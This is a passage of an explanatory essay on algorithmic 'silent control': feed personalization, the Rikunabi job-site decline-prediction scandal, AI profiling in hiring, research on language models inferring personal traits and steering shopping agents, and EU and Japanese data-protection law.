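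Most of the students had limited who could see their posts. Such settings keep out strangers but do little to stop the company from building a profile. Several students worried more about misuse by other users than by companies, and those who expected companies to reuse their data were not significantly more likely to restrict what they disclosed. One student preferred to give accurate details because this improved the personalised services. Orito and colleagues suggest that the business models are too opaque for users to see what they give up for a free service. They ask companies to explain clearly how they collect, use and sell data.

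Orito's later work with Fukuta and Murata moves towards how people think about risk. NII lists a 2024 paper by the three on risk assessments by "cognitively frugal consumers", presumably meaning people who put as little thought as they can into such decisions. If most customers are like that, they may not read even a very clear explanation.

Users seem to have become more aware that algorithms select what they see. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) recounts an early study in which more than half of 40 Facebook users didn't know that an algorithm chose what appeared in their News Feed. The sample was small, but *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) also says that early research found users weren't always aware of algorithms, while more recent work finds them struggling to make sense of the ones they do know about. The young adults studied in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences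 in News Curation* (2026) believed that social media algorithms rely mainly on patterns of engagement, which is broadly correct. It would be hard to use TikTok today without some idea that its content is personalized, since the main feed is called "For You".

Many people now know that a system selects content for them, and to that extent the control is no longer silent. It is harder for them to know what the system left out. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* also compared a feed built to maximise engagement with feeds that users had curated. They readily saw differences, and said that the curated feeds offered more diverse viewpoints. Ordinary users rarely get to make this comparison, which Aya could make only by looking at Ben's screen. *The Ranking Effect* also found that users paid more attention to higher-ranked posts,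 even though they may not have recognised rank as an influence.

### Changing the feed or turning it off

Users who notice a problem may still not know how to fix it. *The Ranking Effect* cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button is meant to affect their recommendations. TikTok has a similar button, but users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

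Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested whether TikTok's "Not Interested" button works, using automated accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. They copied each account's viewing history onto several new accounts. Over the next 200 videos, some of these skipped every video on the topic, while others marked each one "Not Interested". Both methods reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed, and the button usually reduced it more. But when accounts went back to watching such videos, the topic often took over the feed again, though less often for betting than for cooking or fitness.

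Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. Another reading is that the system was showing viewers what they had started watching again. That is reasonable for cooking videos, but less so for someone trying to give up a habit. The details may not hold for long, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that findings from such audits are hard to reproduce and soon out of date.

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. This is nearly the switch that would answer the consent objection in Aya's case. Companies don't have to make that version the default, however, and it is hard to tell how many Europeans use it.

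X offers a rough guide, because Americans could already choose between its two feeds in 2023. Gauthier and colleagues found that 76% of their participants were using the default algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. That is more than one might expect for a setting that people have to choose, but we can't tell from these figures why the others kept the default. Some probably preferred the algorithmic feed, as the fall in use on Kalra's app would suggest, and others may never have thought about it.

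Turning the algorithm off may also come too late to undo its effects. People in the X experiment who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following afterwards. The chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so it still includes those activists.

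## Algorithmic decisions and AI-driven profiling

In an algorithmic decision, a computed score wholly or largely settles something like a job or a loan. Such decisions limit what a person is offered, while personalization limits what a person sees. The difference matters most when the person finds out what she missed. If Aya hears of a book that her shop didn't show her, she can order it, but she can't accept a job that nobody offered her. In both cases she may never find out. A company that turns her down rarely tells her about a score, and one that would have approached her but for the score has no reason to tell her anything.

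Personalised pricing is only partly visible to the customer. In surveillance pricing, as American regulators call it, a business sets a person's price using their shopping history, browsing, location or demographics. If the bookshop charges Aya ¥1,800 for a novel it offers Ben for ¥1,500, she sees the book but not the lower price. National Law Review's *The BR Privacy & Security Download* (2026) reports that California's attorney general has begun sending inquiries about the practice to retailers, grocers and hotels.

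Orito's abstracts are about information, so the extension to offers is not Orito's. It seems natural, because the same kind of profile can be used for both.

### The Rikunabi scores

The best Japanese test case is a 2019 scandal that Kudo, Arai and Ema (2020) reconstruct in detail in *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting*. Japanese companies recruit graduating students in one annual round, so a strong student may collect several informal offers and turn most of them down, and companies then struggle to find a replacement. Recruit Career ran Rikunabi, one of the country's largest job sites, where about 800,000 students had registered for the 2020 round. In March 2018, the company began selling employers predictions of which applicants would drop out or decline an offer.

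For each client, Recruit Career compared the previous year's applicants who had accepted an offer with those who had declined, and used the differences to score the current year's students. The data included each student's university, faculty and department, information from the employer, and cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. Recruit Career matched its own cookies with the client's to connect a student's activity on the two sites. At first the shared data alone didn't identify anyone, but from March 2019 the companies also exchanged identifying information.

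The score ran from 0 to 1, and Recruit Career converted it into one to five stars if the client wanted. A score of 0.4 didn't mean a 40% chance of declining, though a busy recruiter could easily have read it that way. Recruit Career scored 74,878 students and sold the results to 34 companies, including Honda, Toyota, Mitsubishi Electric and Aflac. Most of the buyers that explained how they had used the scores said they had followed up with candidates, while Mitsubishi Electric said it had analysed the behaviour of people who declined.

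Students knew very little about this. In the privacy policy on its registration screen, Recruit Career said it might analyse cookies and pass information to clients to help with recruitment, and promised that clients wouldn't use it for selection. Students could hardly have guessed from this that employers would receive predictions of their disloyalty. Recruit Career also lacked valid consent to the policy from 7,983 students, partly because it had failed to update some of its screens.

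On 9 July 2019 the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, questioned Recruit Career at a closed hearing. The company suspended the service on 31 July, the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun broke the story the next evening, and the company ended the service on 5 August. On 26 August the commission issued its first formal recommendation since its creation in 2016, objecting to weak security controls and to the transfer of the 7,983 students' data without consent. In September the Tokyo Labour Bureau added guidance under employment law, which Kudo and colleagues interpret as a reminder that a job agency has obligations to jobseekers as well as employers. Neither body fined the company.

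The case clearly shows the first steps of silent control. A firm continually collected data, built profiles and sorted people into categories without their noticing. The case doesn't show that anyone lost anything as a result. Kudo and colleagues describe no student who missed an offer because of a score, and a student with five stars may even have received extra attention from an employer anxious not to lose them. Control also depended less on architecture than in Orito's argument, because a recruiter looked at the stars and decided what to do, restrained only by a promise not to use them to accept or reject anyone. One personnel manager told the press that, between equally good students, it was efficient to focus on those with a 5% chance of declining rather than 50%, which is hard to distinguish from selection.

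The regulator's case about consent also covered only part of the problem. It concerned 7,983 students, about 11% of those whom Recruit Career scored. The other 89% had no idea what the employer was looking at either, but they would have had little to complain about if consent were all that mattered.

### What current AI adds

Some newspapers called the Rikunabi service artificial intelligence, but Kudo and colleagues think it probably wasn't sophisticated enough to use machine learning. Japanese employers have since gone further. *Utilization of AI Profiling in Talent Evaluation* (Takano, Bain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the telecoms company SoftBank uses AI to grade application forms and video interviews. The system passes candidates who meet its criteria, and staff review everyone it would fail. This is a sensible safeguard because no one is rejected without a human decision, but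 it works only if the reviewers are willing to overrule the system. The convenience-store chain Lawson announced AI interviews of 30 to 50 minutes for graduates joining in April 2026.

Language models can also build profiles from ordinary writing, whereas Recruit Career needed records of what students had clicked on. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used language models to link pseudonymous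 accounts to the people behind them or to their other accounts. The models found up to 68% of the true matches, with nine in ten of their proposed matches correct.

Researchers ran these tests, so they show what a firm could infer but not whether firms do so. Still, they suggest that consent to collection is an even weaker protection than it seemed. Aya can refuse to tell a shop her income and still reveal it in a product review. If a shop labelled 10,000 customers using guesses that were 85% accurate, about 1,500 would have a wrong label they had never seen.

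People tell chatbots much more than they put in a review. Since April 2025 ChatGPT has been able to draw on a user's past conversations, which makes its answers more useful but also gives it something like a profile of the user. One fear is that a chatbot could use this information to persuade. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the AI and human debaters weren't equally persuasive.

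In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Personalising the arguments changed opinions by less than one extra percentage point on average, whereas training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. This study is probably the better guide because it had about 85 times as many participants and covered 707 political issues, but neither study tested a chatbot that had interacted with the same person for years.

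The result is reassuring about manipulation but less informative about silent control, which doesn't require persuasion. If Aya asks a chatbot for three good laptops, the important question may be why it left out others.

Personal agents, which browse and buy on a user's behalf, take this furthest. The bookshop showed Aya 20 books, but if she asks an agent to buy her a raincoat, she may see only the one that arrives. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had agents shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and labels. All the models favoured products in the top row, though the favoured column varied by model, and they were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored". In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents dealt with other agents. The buyers tended to take the first proposal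 they received, so replying quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

The agent's own tendencies remove the options, without needing a profile of the user. Probably nobody intended this, and the user is even less likely to notice than someone looking at a feed. On the other hand, an agent could be the best defence yet against silent control, because it could check five bookshops in a few seconds or compare the price Aya gets with the price a stranger gets. Much depends on whether the company that supplies the agent also earns money from the sellers.

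### Dividuals and the question of blame

Orito's arguments from 2009 to 2011 predate these systems, and the application to language models, agents and hiring scores is not Orito's. In later work, Orito first asked what profiling does to a person's standing as a person. NII lists a 2014 paper by Orito and Murata, *Dividualisation: objectified and partialised human beings*. It came out during a research project that Murata led from 2013 to 2016 with Orito as a co-investigator.

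KAKEN's outline of Murata and Orito's project, *Cross-cultural analysis on alienation caused by ICT-based services and organisational social responsibility*, describes an environment in which organisations collect people's data to provide personalised services, and so treat them as "dividuals, not individuals". Murata, writing alone in 2017, explains that a dividual is a divisible being, and that a set of personal data represents one specific aspect of that being. In the Rikunabi case, for example, an employer could consider a student's likelihood of refusing separately from whatever was making the student hesitate. Murata and Orito connect this treatment to alienation and warn that it may change people's ideas of what an individual is.

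One could reply that every application form reduces a person to separate pieces of information. A bank can lend money without knowing its customers as whole people, and many customers would prefer that. The idea seems more useful for explaining how mistakes happen. A recruiter who has only a student's star rating can't ask, as they could in person, why the student was reading about a rival company. The larger claim about alienation would need evidence of how people's ideas of themselves change over many years.

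In 2020 Orito wrote directly about AI in *Post-Truth Society*, as the third of four authors, after Yamazaki and Murata. The paper makes recognisably the same argument as Orito's earlier work, with machine learning in place of the dataveillance system. It argues that as people come to depend on AI-based systems, the systems would ultimately "determine what people can know". It refers to Pariser's filter bubble but not to silent control.

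Yamazaki and colleagues add an argument about responsibility, starting from four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996. Many people build a system together, everyone accepts that software has bugs, people blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. They think machine learning makes all this worse because even the engineers can't fully predict or control what a system will do. They also say that online services shift the burden to customers by making them accept long terms and conditions. In the paper's subtitle, they describe the result as a society "where no one is responsible".

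One of their examples is an advert that doesn't suit the person who receives it. Most people would ignore it, but it may be a sign that the company has profiled them wrongly, and the same false profile could affect them for years.

Yamazaki and colleagues also propose a broader definition of a bug, as any system behaviour that its developers didn't intend and that harms people, even when the code has no error. The only fix may be to turn the system off. This definition partly answers the earlier question of whom to blame for unintentional silent control, since a company that learns of a bug normally has to fix it. As remedies, they suggest that companies consider ethics from the design stage, that both engineers and users receive education, and that an independent body issue professional licences.

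"No one is responsible" seems too strong for the cases so far. At Rikunabi, the regulator established within weeks who had done what, and Recruit Career's president apologised at a press conference. The company had designed the scores, 34 clients had bought them, and each could have chosen differently. The difficulty was that nobody outside these companies knew there was anything to hold them responsible for. The phrase may fit better where agents from several companies deal with one another, because the harm may come from a combination that no single company tested.

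### What the law requires

The best-known rule on algorithmic decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions where a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

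Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the rule. In December 2023 the court ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that argued it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. By that reasoning, if Recruit Career had operated in Europe, it might have been making decisions about students, but only if employers relied heavily on the stars, which they denied doing.

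The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit check. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that sending a complicated formula isn't enough. If the company claims the material is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

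Japan has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its legislators closed one gap after Rikunabi. Since April 2022, a firm that passes on cookie data and expects the recipient to link it to a named individual must check that the person has consented.

The Diet passed the latest amendment on 10 July 2026. According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), it introduces administrative fines for the first time and also affects foreign companies that serve people in Japan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya, yapay zekayı desteklemek için kişisel verilerin kullanılabilmesini sağlayan yasayı kabul etti* (2026) reports that penalties apply when the data of more than 1,000 people is misused, a threshold that the Rikunabi case, with 7,983 students, would have exceeded. But the amendment also lets organisations collect personal data without consent if they use it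 only for statistics or AI development. Watanabe, a lawyer who followed the bill, reports that this exception was the most disputed issue in the Diet because it covers sensitive data, such as medical histories with names and addresses attached.

The exception shouldn't cover scoring a particular student, since that is neither statistics nor development, but it might cover training a model that another firm later uses to score students. *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would require a public web page naming both parties to each exempt data-sharing deal. This would help journalists and researchers more than individuals, who would still have to guess whether their own records were included.

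The amendment doesn't appear to create a right against automated decisions. Watanabe's (2026) guide, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, has chapters on subjects such as biometric data, children under 16, contractors and fines, but none on profiling. Most of the law takes effect on a date to be set within two years of its promulgation on 17 July 2026, though some of the penalties start on 17 January 2027. So as of late 2026, a Japanese student's protection against another case like Rikunabi still depends mainly on rules about consent and the purposes for which firms use data.

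### Explanations for people who don't know to ask

A right to an explanation is useful to someone like the Austrian phone customer, who asked for a contract, was refused and wanted to know why. The explanation may reveal a wrong address or a debt that belongs to somebody else. But if an employer plans to phone Ben about a vacancy and decides against it after seeing his score, Ben receives no refusal, so he has no occasion to ask for an explanation.

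European law partly covers this by requiring companies to tell people that they make automated decisions that fall under Article 22. But companies may put this information in a privacy policy, which most of the students Orito surveyed didn't read. Telling people at the time of the decision would work better, but this is hard to do when the decision is not to contact them. It is also unclear whether leaving Ben off a call list would be significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

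Even people who receive an explanation may not be able to act on it. An applicant can't challenge a computer directly and may not know whom to petition instead (Blog of the APA, 2023). Along with the explanation, applicants need access to a person with the authority to change the result.

Everyone else needs somebody to look on their behalf. In the Rikunabi case a regulator and a newspaper did this, and Recruit Career found most of the details only after they started asking questions. Regulators can inspect the scores of thousands of people at once and compare who was invited with who wasn't, which no student could do. They also need the power to act on what they find. In BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), the law professor Katsuya Uga says that Japan's law set such strict conditions for issuing orders that the commission had made only one emergency order in 20 years. Uga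 welcomes the amendment's relaxing of those conditions. But the legislators didn't include lawsuits by consumer groups, who could have sued on behalf of people like Ben without waiting for them to notice.
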